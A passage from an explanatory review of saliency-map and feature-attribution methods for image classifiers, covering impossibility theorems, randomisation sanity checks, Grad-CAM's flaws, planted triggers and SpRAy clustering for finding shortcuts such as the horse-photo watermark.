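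The gradient at one input is as informative as possible for linear functions, because it describes the whole model, but it is completely uninformative for the set of all differentiable functions with outputs between -1 and 1. The proof takes any function in this set and changes it only in a tiny region around the input, so that it has the required gradient there. Its values at the other points don't change, so the functions with that gradient can fit random labels as well as the full set can.

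A trained network isn't an arbitrary differentiable function, and the paper deals with tabular data, leaving images to future work. Its positive results are probably more useful in practice. Gradients become informative if we also know, from a source other than the map, that the function has small slopes and little curvature, or that the explanation is guaranteed to hold throughout a region around the input.

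### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a sharper result about one family of methods. They consider someone who wants to know how a moderate change to one feature of a given input would affect the model's output. With an X-ray, that person might ask whether the pixels of a watermark affect the predicted probability of disease. The person sees the attribution and has to choose between two answers, such as "no effect" and "some effect".

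The theorem applies to methods with two properties. Completeness is the adding-up property of Integrated Gradients from the first section, with the outputs averaged if the baseline contains more than one input:

$$\sum_j \Phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

Here $\Phi_j$ is the attribution of feature $j$ for the input $x$, and $X$ is drawn from the baseline, which may be a single black image or the whole training set. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. Integrated Gradients is also linear. SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values that replaces "missing" features with values from other examples, has both properties too.

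The setting must also meet two conditions. The baseline must sometimes lie outside the range of changes in question, as a black image normally does. The class of possible models must include functions that behave in any chosen way near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Fairly small ReLU networks meet this second condition.

Under these conditions, no rule for reading the attribution is guaranteed to beat guessing. Let sensitivity be the chance of correctly reporting an effect, and specificity the chance of correctly reporting no effect, each for the least favourable model in the class. Then

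$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Tossing a coin or always answering "some effect" reaches the limit without looking at the model. The coin gives a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5, and always answering "some effect" gives a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0.

The reason is easiest to see with a single pixel. Say its brightness is 0.8, the baseline is 0, and the question is what happens between 0.7 and 0.9. Here are three models that depend only on this pixel, with straight lines between the values shown:

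| | Output at 0 | at 0.7 | at 0.8 | at 0.9 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Model B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Model C | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When a model depends on only one feature, completeness and linearity require that feature's attribution to be the output at 0.8 minus the output at 0. The pixel therefore gets an attribution of zero in Model B, which is very sensitive to it in the range that matters, and 0.5 in Model C, which ignores it in that range. The general proof uses the same idea. Whatever the model's behaviour near the input, we can keep it fixed and change the function further away to give the attribution any value.

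Somebody had to design these models, and training might never produce anything like them. The theorem is about guarantees, so it can't settle this, and Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also looked at averages. For a simple family of curves with a randomly chosen coefficient and a suitable baseline, they found that the sign of the attribution did not match the direction of the slope between a quarter and half of the time.

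They also ran experiments on trained networks, including convolutional networks for three collections of small images. For each collection, they trained ten networks, took 20 test images, sampled ten pixels and changed each one by up to 10% of its range. They then used the attributions to predict whether brightening a pixel would raise the output more than darkening it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that pixel. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME also did so on the images, but sometimes did much better on tabular data.

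This weakens the objection, but the image test is also harsh, because people don't read heatmaps one pixel at a time and a single pixel usually has little effect on the output. The theorem extends to groups of pixels, but the experiment doesn't show how well a bright region predicts the effect of changing that whole region.

### Asking the model directly

The positive result in the same paper is almost embarrassingly simple. To find out whether the output changes when a feature changes, change the feature many times at random and look at the output. This never reports an effect that isn't there. If the output's slope is at most $L$, the changes range up to $\delta$, and the effect reaches at least $\varepsilon$ somewhere in that range, then $n$ evaluations find it with a probability of at least

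$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

The slope limit matters because it prevents a large effect from being confined to an extremely narrow range of feature values. If the slope is at most 1, the feature changes by up to 5% and the effect is 1%, each try has a 40% chance of success, so five tries give a chance of about 92%. But the number of tries needed grows exponentially with the number of features. For a watermark of ten pixels, the researchers calculate that a sensitivity of over 90% takes roughly 20,000 evaluations. A real watermark covers far more than ten pixels, so in practice people would have to give up the guarantee and test a few sensible changes, such as removing the watermark altogether.

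### What the theorems leave open

The theorems don't apply to linear models, for which the common methods give the right answer. They also don't rule out the plain gradient, which isn't complete and which Bilodeau and colleagues prove reliable for small enough changes. They cover methods that hide parts of the picture only if those methods satisfy both properties. And they don't apply to someone who combines the map with other knowledge, such as how the network was trained or what it does with other pictures.

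The theorem is about what people can't infer from methods such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP, which do satisfy completeness and linearity. Some later descriptions are looser. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey, for example, reports the theorem as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. A separate theorem in *The Attribution Impossibility*, which has a machine-checked proof, is closer to that description. It shows that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once, because equally good models may rank them differently.

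The replies have mostly changed the theorem's assumptions rather than disputed its proof. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, argue that completeness is too restrictive, partly because together with other common requirements it forces every method to resemble the gradient multiplied by the input when the model is nearly linear. They keep only linearity and build attributions from simple functions that are 1 inside a box and 0 outside. The theorem doesn't cover methods that drop completeness, but this doesn't show that the new attributions predict what the model will do.

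In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) construct a function of two features for data that lie on a ring. The SHAP value of the first feature is zero at every point on the ring, yet the output clearly depends on that feature. So even accurate explanations for every possible data point can miss a dependence. This happens because SHAP evaluates the function on combinations of features that never occur in the data, and the values there can cancel the feature's effect.

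The proposed fix is to shuffle each feature separately across the dataset and also compute SHAP values on the shuffled examples. If a feature's SHAP value is zero on every possible combination of feature values, the model is guaranteed not to need that feature. This test is awkward for photographs, because shuffling every pixel separately would produce something like television static, and a SHAP value above zero might reflect only how the network responds to static.

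### How many maps would it take to find a rare shortcut?

Even if a heatmap always revealed a shortcut when the image contained one, a few maps might not be enough to find it. If a share $p$ of the images contain the shortcut, the chance that none of $n$ randomly chosen maps shows it is $(1-p)^n$.

| Share of images with the shortcut | Chance that 10 maps miss it | Chance that 100 maps miss it | Maps needed for a 95% chance of finding it |
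|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | almost zero | 14 |
| 5% | 60% | 0.6% | 59 |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 299 |

Most people won't look carefully at a hundred maps, and even someone who did would miss a shortcut present in 1% of images more than a third of the time. If none of the hundred maps shows the shortcut, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that it is present in fewer than about 3% of images.

Viewers probably won't notice the shortcut in every map that shows it. If the shortcut affects 20% of the images and viewers notice it only half of the time, their chance of spotting it in any one map falls from 20% to 10%, and their chance of missing it in all ten maps rises from 11% to 35%.

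Choosing the images well can make a shortcut much easier to find. A shortcut in 1% of all images may appear in only one class, like a watermark on some photographs of horses. If that class makes up 5% of the dataset, the shortcut is in 20% of its images, and 14 maps from that class are enough for a 95% chance of finding it. But this requires looking at the right class. Alqaraawi and colleagues knew of only two earlier papers on how to choose which maps people should see.

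A shortcut can also be rare in the available images but common where people use the model. Randomly sampling the available images does not solve this problem.

### When one map is enough

A single accurate map is still useful. It can show that a feature affected the output at least once, which is a good reason to investigate if that feature should never matter.

The husky on snow is the clearest case, because the map of that one mistake was enough to raise a correct suspicion. It helped that the shortcut was common enough for almost any map of a wolf from the training data to raise the same suspicion.

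Other suspicions are less certain. *RISE* (2018), which introduces a method that hides random parts of a picture, shows a ResNet50 network confusing a black sheep with a cow, and suggests that black sheep may have been scarce in the training data. The map can show that the evidence for "cow" came from the sheep, but not which feature of the sheep mattered. It is only a guess that the colour or a shortage of black sheep caused the error, and testing it would mean recolouring the sheep or counting the training pictures.

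Alqaraawi and colleagues give an example with a little more support. When their VGG16 network correctly labelled a photograph "train", the map highlighted the rails below the train. The map for another photograph, wrongly labelled "train", highlighted lines that look like rails. They suggest only that the network may be relying on rails. One could test this by showing it photographs of trains with the rails covered and photographs of empty tracks, and checking which it labels "train".

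## Does a heatmap depend on what the model has learned?

Some well-known methods can produce almost the same heatmap after the network's weights are replaced with random numbers, so the accuracy we assumed in the last section is not guaranteed.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared heatmaps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness. It uses neither a classifier nor training data, so it can't explain a prediction. But given a photograph of a bird, it draws the bird's outline, which looks a lot like some heatmaps. People could easily take that outline as evidence that the classifier recognised the bird by its shape.

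### The two tests

Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests that an edge detector would fail. The first destroys what the network has learned, one layer after another:

1. Make a heatmap of a picture with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the last layer with random numbers and make the map again.
3. Do the same to the layer before it, and continue until the whole network is random.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

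They ran this test in 17 steps on Inception v3, a convolutional network for ImageNet, and on smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They compared the heatmaps using three similarity measures. Spearman's rank correlation compares the order of the pixels from least to most important, and is 1 when the orders are the same and about 0 when they are unrelated. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern, patch by patch. HOG compares the directions of the edges in the two maps.

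In the second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training pictures, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7, and trained a new network until it gave the shuffled label for more than 95% of them. The network could only do this by memorising the pictures' labels, and it did no better than guessing on new pictures. The researchers then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

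| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Map changes | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and becomes more disconnected |
| Guided Backpropagation | Almost no change | Some change, but most of the digit stays highlighted |
| Integrated Gradients, gradient times input | Signs change, outline of the object remains | Signs change, outline of the object remains |

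Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the plain gradient and Grad-CAM pass. Guided Backpropagation fails, and so does Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map.

The mixed result for Integrated Gradients comes from its formula, which multiplies an average gradient by the pixel's distance from the baseline. With a black baseline, bright parts of a picture tend to get large attributions whatever the gradient is. Gradient times input has the same problem in a simpler form. Here are four pixels, each with a gradient of 1 or -1:

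| Pixel | Brightness | Gradient times input, trained network | Gradient times input, random network |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.6 | -0.6 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.3 | -0.3 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If we ignore the signs, the two maps are identical and their rank correlation is 1. With the signs, the correlation is 0.2. Its average over every combination of signs that the random network could have produced is exactly 0. Similarly, in Inception, the correlation with signs fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but people could still make out the bird several steps later.

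These tests can rule a method out for some purposes, but they can't show that it is right. A map that stays the same when the weights change is useless for finding faults in the model, while a map that changes may still highlight the wrong pixels. In the original experiments, the results also depended partly on the similarity measure. For Inception, Grad-CAM's SSIM scores were close to those of the two methods that failed.

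### Why people dispute the verdicts

The critics accept that an explanation should depend on the model's weights, but they disagree about what an unchanged map means and how to measure change.

A map can have good reason to be the same for a trained network and a random one. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a picture from MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, contains only a digit. The correct map for a trained network therefore highlights the digit, and the correct map for a random network may do the same.

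They therefore designed tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to identify the addition and another to identify the digit. In another, each picture combined two small ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, but only the espresso mattered for the label. Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlighted the object that determined the label, and the maps from random networks looked clearly different.

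Guided Backpropagation can depend on what the network has learned. But the evidence for this consists of example maps, and we can conclude little from it about ordinary photographs. For those, the method may still produce nearly the same map whatever the network has learned.

The order in which layers are randomised also matters. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) note in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that when only the last layers are random, the early ones keep their learned behaviour. If those early layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, later layers can't either, and a faithful map should leave the lake dark both before and after randomisation. When they kept VGG-16 intact up to layer 12 and randomised the rest, the maps from layer-wise relevance propagation retained much of their structure in this way.

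Strong activations also tend to remain influential when weights are randomised. Suppose one group of activations is five times as strong as another group of the same size. If random weights give the strong group a positive total, the weak group has only about a 6% chance of contributing more. In ResNet-34, where some connections skip over layers, randomising a single layer left the class scores clearly correlated with the original ones. The network had changed little, so the heatmap should have stayed similar.

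Binder and colleagues' other objection is that the similarity measures reward noise. One factor in the formula for SSIM is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two maps in a patch, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated, the covariance is zero and the whole factor is close to zero, which counts as an excellent result in this test. A program that draws random dots would therefore do extremely well. Plain gradients are noisy too, so some of their success may come from the noise.

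Binder and colleagues got a very different ranking from another kind of test. Using 1000 ImageNet pictures and three convolutional networks, they replaced the 30 patches that each method rated highest with blurred copies, one after another. Guided Backpropagation and several kinds of relevance propagation were clearly better than the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients at finding patches that mattered. But this result may depend on how the pixels are removed, since Guided Backpropagation did poorly in the later test by Tětková and Hansen, who blacked them out. Binder and colleagues recommend using randomisation only to test whether the weights affect the map at all, not to rank the methods that pass.

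Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test. One of their versions starts with the first layer and smooths the maps as SmoothGrad does, with 50 noisy copies, before comparing them. The other avoids comparing maps directly. It measures how complex the map is for the trained network ($e$) and for a fully random one ($\hat{e}$), using the entropy $\xi$ of the attribution values, and calculates the relative increase:

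$$\frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

A large increase is a good sign because the output of a random network is also more disordered. By this measure, Guided Backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the 2018 result.

The repaired tests are not very reliable either. Hedström and colleagues included meaningless random maps as a control, and these did not always rank last. On a scale from 0 to 1, the original test and the two new ones scored between 0.52 and 0.74 for reliability. The yes-or-no test is also very easy to pass. All ten real methods passed it because their heatmaps changed at least somewhat when the weights did.

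### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the original check, and the result still depends on the measure. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), which introduces several new heatmap methods, applied it to VGG16 by randomising the last three layers. Lower numbers mean that the map changed more:

| Method | HOG | Spearman, with signs | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.188 | 0.416 | 0.353 |
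| Integrated Gradients | 0.303 | 0.102 | 0.584 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.365 | 0.274 | 0.716 |
| Deconvolution | 0.985 | 0.999 | 0.481 |

Guided Backpropagation builds on Deconvolution, an older method. The order of the pixels in Deconvolution's heatmaps hardly changed, but it did better than Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT by SSIM.

Another measure, cosine similarity, can stay close to 1 even when a heatmap has changed a lot. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) describes a transformer that produces its own heatmaps. After randomisation, only 10.9% of the most highly rated patches were the same, about what would be expected by chance, yet the new maps had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the old ones. Judged by that score alone, the heatmaps would seem to have clearly failed the test. Cosine similarity is high whenever both maps are positive and fairly even. For example, the values 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 have a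 cosine similarity of 0.98 with the same values in reverse order.

People can interpret the same results differently. *FedXCrop* (2026) tested a crop disease classifier on 40 pictures. Randomising the final classifying layer reduced the correlation with the original maps to 0.39 for Grad-CAM and 0.75 for SmoothGrad. The paper concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails, because much of its map reflects simple structure in the image and not what the classifier learned. However, SmoothGrad's correlation fell to between 0.20 and 0.32 when earlier layers, whose weights were also learned in training, were randomised too. By the argument of Binder and colleagues, SmoothGrad may simply have depended on different layers from Grad-CAM.

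*Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists SmoothGrad as passing the randomisation check, based on the 2018 experiments, and the Grad-CAM family as having mixed results. It warns that the outcome can vary with the software, network and dataset, and gives no randomisation results for LIME or RISE. So a claim that a method "passes" means little unless it specifies the network, layers, measure and treatment of signs. The check remains a minimum requirement, but there is little support for using it to choose the best method.

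### How Grad-CAM can highlight what the network cannot see

Grad-CAM passed the 2018 tests, but it can still highlight parts of a picture that have no effect on the output. *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, IJCAI 2025) demonstrated this with a network built so that it cannot use part of the picture.

They started from VGG16, removed its final pooling step, and cut every connection from the bottom nine rows of the last 14 by 14 feature maps to the next layer. Each cell in the remaining five rows covers a large area of the picture, so most of the picture could still affect the output, but the bottom 54 of its 224 rows of pixels (24%) could not. They trained this network on ImageNet, and it was right 66.5% of the time, compared with 71.5% for the same network without the cut.

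The test pictures showed two objects of the same class, one of them in the strip that the network couldn't see. The researchers then measured how much of the heatmap's strength was in that strip:

$$\mu = \frac{\lVert \text{map in the unseen strip} \rVert_2}{\lVert \text{whole map} \rVert_2}$$

Each norm is the square root of the sum of the squared values, so a completely even map would score about 0.49, not 0.24. On pictures assembled from ImageNet photographs, Grad-CAM averaged 0.227, and six related methods averaged between 0.199 and 0.517. The correct score is zero, which only HiResCAM achieved.

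The error occurs because Grad-CAM averages the gradient over the whole feature map. Suppose a feature map has an activation of 2 in a cell that the network uses and 3 in a cell that it can't use. The gradients are 1 and 0, so their average is 0.5. Grad-CAM multiplies both activations by this average, giving 1 and 1.5, so the cell that the network can't use looks brighter. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its own gradient, giving 2 and 0.

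Few real networks have a blind strip, but an ordinary VGG can also give the same feature different weight in different places, and this difference is lost when Grad-CAM averages the gradient. Other networks, such as ResNet50, avoid the problem. ResNet50 averages each of its last feature maps and then applies a single linear layer, so the gradient is the same in every cell of a given map. At that layer, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce the same heatmap apart from its overall scale.

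### Planted triggers and radiologists' outlines

The blind strip shows where a map should be dark, and researchers can learn where one should be bright by corrupting a network on purpose. They might paste a small patch into some of the training pictures and give those pictures a false label, so the network learns to produce that label whenever the patch appears. If removing the patch from a new picture restores the correct label, the patch caused the error, and a faithful map should highlight it.

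Researchers tried sixteen heatmap methods on ImageNet networks that had been corrupted to respond to a trigger, and the maps often failed to identify it. The conditions were favourable because the pictures contained the trigger and the researchers knew what to look for. Someone checking an unfamiliar network may have no picture that contains the trigger. They would also have to notice the trigger in the map, which user studies test separately. A trigger can also be a visual style applied to the whole picture, which leaves no specific location for a heatmap to mark.

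A common test in medicine compares heatmaps with outlines drawn by experts. For a 2022 benchmark of chest X-rays, radiologists outlined ten findings, including enlarged hearts, fluid around the lungs and collapsed lungs. The benchmark covered seven heatmap methods on several convolutional networks. One measure was whether the brightest point of the map fell inside the outline. The other was the area shared by the outline and the highlighted region, divided by the total area they cover together. If the outline covers 100 squares, the highlighted region covers 150 and they share 50, the second measure is 50/200, or 0.25.

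Grad-CAM generally matched the outlines best, but all seven methods did significantly worse than a separate group of radiologists. Grad-CAM was furthest behind the radiologists on findings that were small or had complicated shapes. Its coarse grid may explain part of this, because a single cell can be larger than the finding.

These results measure localisation, which is how well the map marks the place where a doctor sees the disease. They don't measure faithfulness, which is how well the map shows what the network used. The pneumonia classifier described earlier relied partly on a metal token that identified the hospital. A faithful map would highlight the token, which lies outside the radiologist's outline, so it could score worse on localisation than an unfaithful map that highlighted only the lung.

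*Hidden Monotonicity* shows the same thing with ordinary photographs, in a control that scored the object's outline as if it were a heatmap. The outline got a perfect 1.000 on both localisation measures, although it contained no information from the network. When a heatmap matches the outline badly, either the heatmap is wrong or the network is using something else, and the localisation measures don't show which. Covering the outlined region and checking whether the network's score falls would help to separate the two.

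Localisation scores can be misleading even as measures of localisation. *Does Explainability Transfer?* found that Grad-CAM and a closely related method scored best on convolutional networks and most transformers when the maps were compared with a box around the object. Comparing the maps with the object's exact shape showed that most of this advantage came from using boxes, which are often so large that a vague blob near the middle of the picture counts as a success.

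### What does passing all the tests establish?

A method that passed all of these tests would produce maps that depend on the weights and the training labels, stay dark over parts of the image that cannot affect the network's output, and highlight a strong, compact feature when there is one. Passing would be good evidence for the method on the tested networks, but the result might not hold for others. *Does Explainability Transfer?* compared 13 methods on eight networks, and rankings from convolutional networks did not carry over reliably to transformers.

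Nor would it guarantee that any particular map is faithful, because measures of faithfulness can disagree even about a single picture. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) discusses several, including sufficiency, which is how well the highlighted part preserves the output by itself, and comprehensiveness, which is how much the output falls without it. Imagine a cat whose ears and whiskers are perfect substitutes, and a network whose score of 0.9 halves if the tail is hidden:

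| Highlighted part | Score with only this part | Drop in score without this part |
|---|---|---|
| Ears | 0.45 | 0 |
| Tail | 0 | 0.45 |

The ears score higher on sufficiency, while the tail scores higher on comprehensiveness. Both measurements are correct, so choosing between them requires deciding which question the map is used to answer. The impossibility theorems still apply to methods such as Integrated Gradients.

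Zhang, Figueroa and Hermanns (2025) reach a harsher conclusion in *Saliency Maps Give a False Sense of Explanability to Image Classifiers*, based on experiments across methods and measures. They argue that existing evaluations rest on hidden assumptions and don't allow a fair or meaningful comparison of heatmaps. They also find that the maps give too little information about how accurate the network is, how its classes are related and what happens when the image changes. None of the tests above checks whether a map provides this information, so a map can pass them all without providing it.

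Because a heatmap depends on the network's weights, researchers can also make it look better by training a different network. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, trained networks on pictures altered to cause mistakes and smoothed the networks' feature maps. The resulting heatmaps concentrated on fewer pixels, and 65 participants found them more trustworthy. On ten ImageNet classes, however, accuracy on normal pictures fell from 96.3% to 66.6%. The cleaner maps apply to the new network, so researchers can't use them to learn what the more accurate one relied on.

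## How can many heatmaps be combined into one summary?

ImageNet has about 1,200 training photographs per class, and hardly anyone would look through that many heatmaps. Software can generate them all and condense them into an average map, a few groups of similar maps or a table. The main difficulty is that the same part of an object appears in different places in different pictures. A cat's ears may be at the top left of one photograph and in the middle of the next, so the software needs some way to match the two regions.

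### Averaging pixel by pixel

The simplest summary is the average of all the maps at each pixel, which works if the important feature is always in the same place, but often it isn't. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, describe a network that recognised some ships by the wheelhouse and others by the sails or the bow. In the average map, the brightest region was just the centre of the picture.

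A feature whose position varies between pictures can almost disappear from an average heatmap. Suppose a watermark appears in 20% of the pictures, in a random corner, with an attribution of 0.8. Each corner then contains it in 5% of the pictures, so the watermark's average attribution there is 0.04. A horse's body that is always near the centre, with an attribution of 0.2, would look five times as bright.

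Object detectors make averaging easier because they draw a box around each object they find, and software can line up the boxes. Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, did this with D-RISE, a version of RISE for detectors. D-RISE hides random parts of a picture thousands of times and gives high values to pixels whose visibility helps the detector produce the same box and label. For each kind of object in MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, they cropped the maps around the detected objects, including some of the surroundings, then resized and averaged the crops.

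The average map for "sink" was bright above the bounding box because the detector had learned to use the faucet, which is usually just above the sink but isn't labeled as part of it in MS-COCO. Even when the boxes are aligned, the parts inside them may not be. The average map for "giraffe", for example, showed left-facing and right-facing bodies on top of each other.

The researchers also planted a shortcut by training YOLOv3, a widely used detector, on photographs with a blue dot at the top left corner of the box around every fire hydrant. The average hydrant map had a clear bright spot in that corner, and a dot on an empty background could trigger a hydrant detection. This test is close to the best case for averaging, because the dot was always in the same place relative to the box.

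### Choosing a few maps to look at

Another option is to leave the maps as they are and choose which ones people should see. Ribeiro and colleagues proposed a procedure for this along with LIME, under the name submodular pick. It starts from a table in which $W_{ij}$ is the size of feature $j$'s weight in the explanation of example $i$. The overall importance of a feature is

$$I_j = \sqrt{\sum_i W_{ij}}$$

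and the value of a selection $V$ is the total importance of the features that appear in it at least once:

$$c(V) = \sum_j \mathbb{1}[\,W_{ij} > 0 \text{ for some } i \in V\,]\; I_j$$

Finding the best selection takes too long for large collections, so the procedure repeatedly adds the example that raises $c(V)$ the most. This always reaches at least 63% of the best possible value. Here is a small example with five pictures and weights of 0 or 1:

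| Picture | Ears | Whiskers | Tail | Watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Importance | 2.00 | 1.73 | 1.41 | 1.00 |

The procedure picks picture 2 first, for a value of 5.15. Pictures 1, 3 and 4 would now add nothing, so it picks picture 5 next and the viewer sees the watermark. A random choice of two pictures would include picture 5 only 40% of the time.

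Ribeiro and colleagues tested the procedure on text. In one simulation, they trained pairs of classifiers on product reviews with ten artificial features that predicted the label in the training and validation data but not in the test data. The two classifiers had almost the same validation accuracy, but one was at least five percentage points more accurate on the test data. A simulated user, who distrusted every artificial feature that appeared in an explanation, had to choose the better classifier. When the user saw only a few explanations, it chose correctly much more often if submodular pick had selected them than if they were selected at random.

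Ribeiro and colleagues left the selection step for images to future work. A word is the same feature in every document, but LIME divides each photograph into its own patches, so the twelfth patch of one is unrelated to the twelfth patch of another. To fill in the table's "ears" and "whiskers" columns, somebody must already have matched those parts across photographs. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest comparing patches by properties such as colour, which might match one patch of snow with another but would probably work less well for ears.

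### Grouping similar maps

Spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, sorts the maps into groups and shows people the groups. Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced it in 2019. It works as follows:

1. Make a heatmap for every picture of a class with layer-wise relevance propagation.
2. Shrink all the maps to the same small size, such as 20 by 20 cells.
3. Link each map to the maps that are most similar to it, cell by cell.
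4. Find groups of maps with many links to each other and few links to the rest.
5. Look at the pictures and maps in each group to work out what they have in common.

The fourth step uses a matrix. Let $w_{ij}$ be 1 if maps $i$ and $j$ have a link and 0 otherwise, let $W$ be the table of these numbers, and let $D$ be a matrix with each map's number of links on its diagonal. The method computes the eigenvalues of

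$$L = D - W$$

These eigenvalues summarise how the links are arranged, and the number of zeros equals the number of completely separate groups. If four maps form two linked pairs, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2. If a weak link with a weight of 0.1 joins the two pairs, they become 0, 0.10, 2.00 and 2.10. The large jump after the second number still indicates two groups. With real maps the groups usually overlap somewhat, so people look for such a jump rather than exact zeros.

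*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) extended SpRAy to larger datasets. The paper uses the same matrix to plot each heatmap as a point in two dimensions, where people can look for small groups that sit apart from most of the points.

### The watermark on the horses

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to two classifiers for PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark with 9,963 photographs and 20 classes. One was a neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older method that feeds statistics about small image patches to a linear model. The two classifiers scored almost the same on "horse", with an average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

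The heatmaps of the Fisher vector classifier fell into four groups. In one, the classifier responded to a horse and rider, and in another to hurdles and other things found at riding events. In the other two, one of portrait and one of landscape pictures, it responded to a copyright notice near the bottom. About a fifth of the horse pictures carried this notice because they came from the same online archive of horse photographs.

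The researchers edited the pictures and confirmed that the classifier relied on the watermark. It no longer recognised the horse in a picture after they removed the watermark, and it detected a horse in a picture of a sports car after they added it. Removing the watermark had almost no effect on the neural network's predictions.

People had already found this watermark by inspecting heatmaps one by one before SpRAy did, according to the longer preprint of the paper. The watermark is on 20% of the pictures, so about a dozen random heatmaps will usually include at least one from a watermarked picture. SpRAy's contribution was to find the same pattern without anyone having to know what to look for.

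The evidence from aeroplanes is stronger because people had looked at the neural network's heatmaps for all 20 classes without noticing the problem. The network needed square pictures, so the software filled the missing strips with pixels copied from the photograph's edge. For an aeroplane in the sky, this usually produced plain blue bands. SpRAy found a small group of aeroplane heatmaps that were bright along the top and bottom borders.

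Lapuschkin and colleagues then filled the strips in other ways. Random noise lowered the aeroplane score the most, while plain sky-blue strips lowered it much less. On pictures without aeroplanes, plain strips of a suitable colour raised the aeroplane score. The network recognised aeroplanes mostly by the aeroplanes themselves. The borders were only an additional cue, which may be why nobody had noticed them.

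### When the watermark moves

SpRAy compares maps cell by cell, so it groups them by where they are bright and has no information about what is there. Imagine maps with only four cells:

| Bright feature | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark at bottom left | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Watermark at bottom right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Hoof at bottom left | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

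The two watermark maps are $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, apart, while the distance between the first watermark map and the hoof map is 0. SpRAy would therefore group the first watermark with the hoof instead of with the second watermark. Hinns and Martens (2025) make this criticism in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* and expect a watermark that changes position to produce a separate cluster for each position.

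The portrait and landscape groups in PASCAL VOC are a mild case of this. *Software for dataset-wide XAI* (Anders, Neumann and colleagues, 2026) repeated the horse analysis with new software and found several small groups, each with a slightly different copyright notice. Someone who looks at all the groups can see that they belong together, but splitting makes each one smaller and easier to miss. A watermark on 60 of 300 pictures would form one group if it stayed in place, but four groups of about 15 if it moved between the corners.

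Even a shortcut that always appears in the same place may not produce a clear cluster. Anders and colleagues added a tiny grey square to the top left corner of half the training pictures in one class, and repeated this for ten pairs of classes from CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs. Accuracy fell for every pair when the square appeared on test pictures of the wrong class, which confirmed that the networks used it. A measure of how well SpRAy's clusters separate rose considerably for some pairs but not consistently for all. However, the measure is automatic, and a person looking at the clusters might have noticed more.

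One possible improvement is to cluster attributions from a deeper layer of the network instead of pixel attributions. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) explain that this can separate features that overlap in the picture, such as a background texture and a colour cast, because different channels of a deep layer tend to respond to them. They also used SpRAy to label which pictures contained a shortcut, so that other methods could correct the model. SpRAy worked less well when the features were complex or when very few pictures broke the link between the shortcut and the class.

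### Averaging inside a named region

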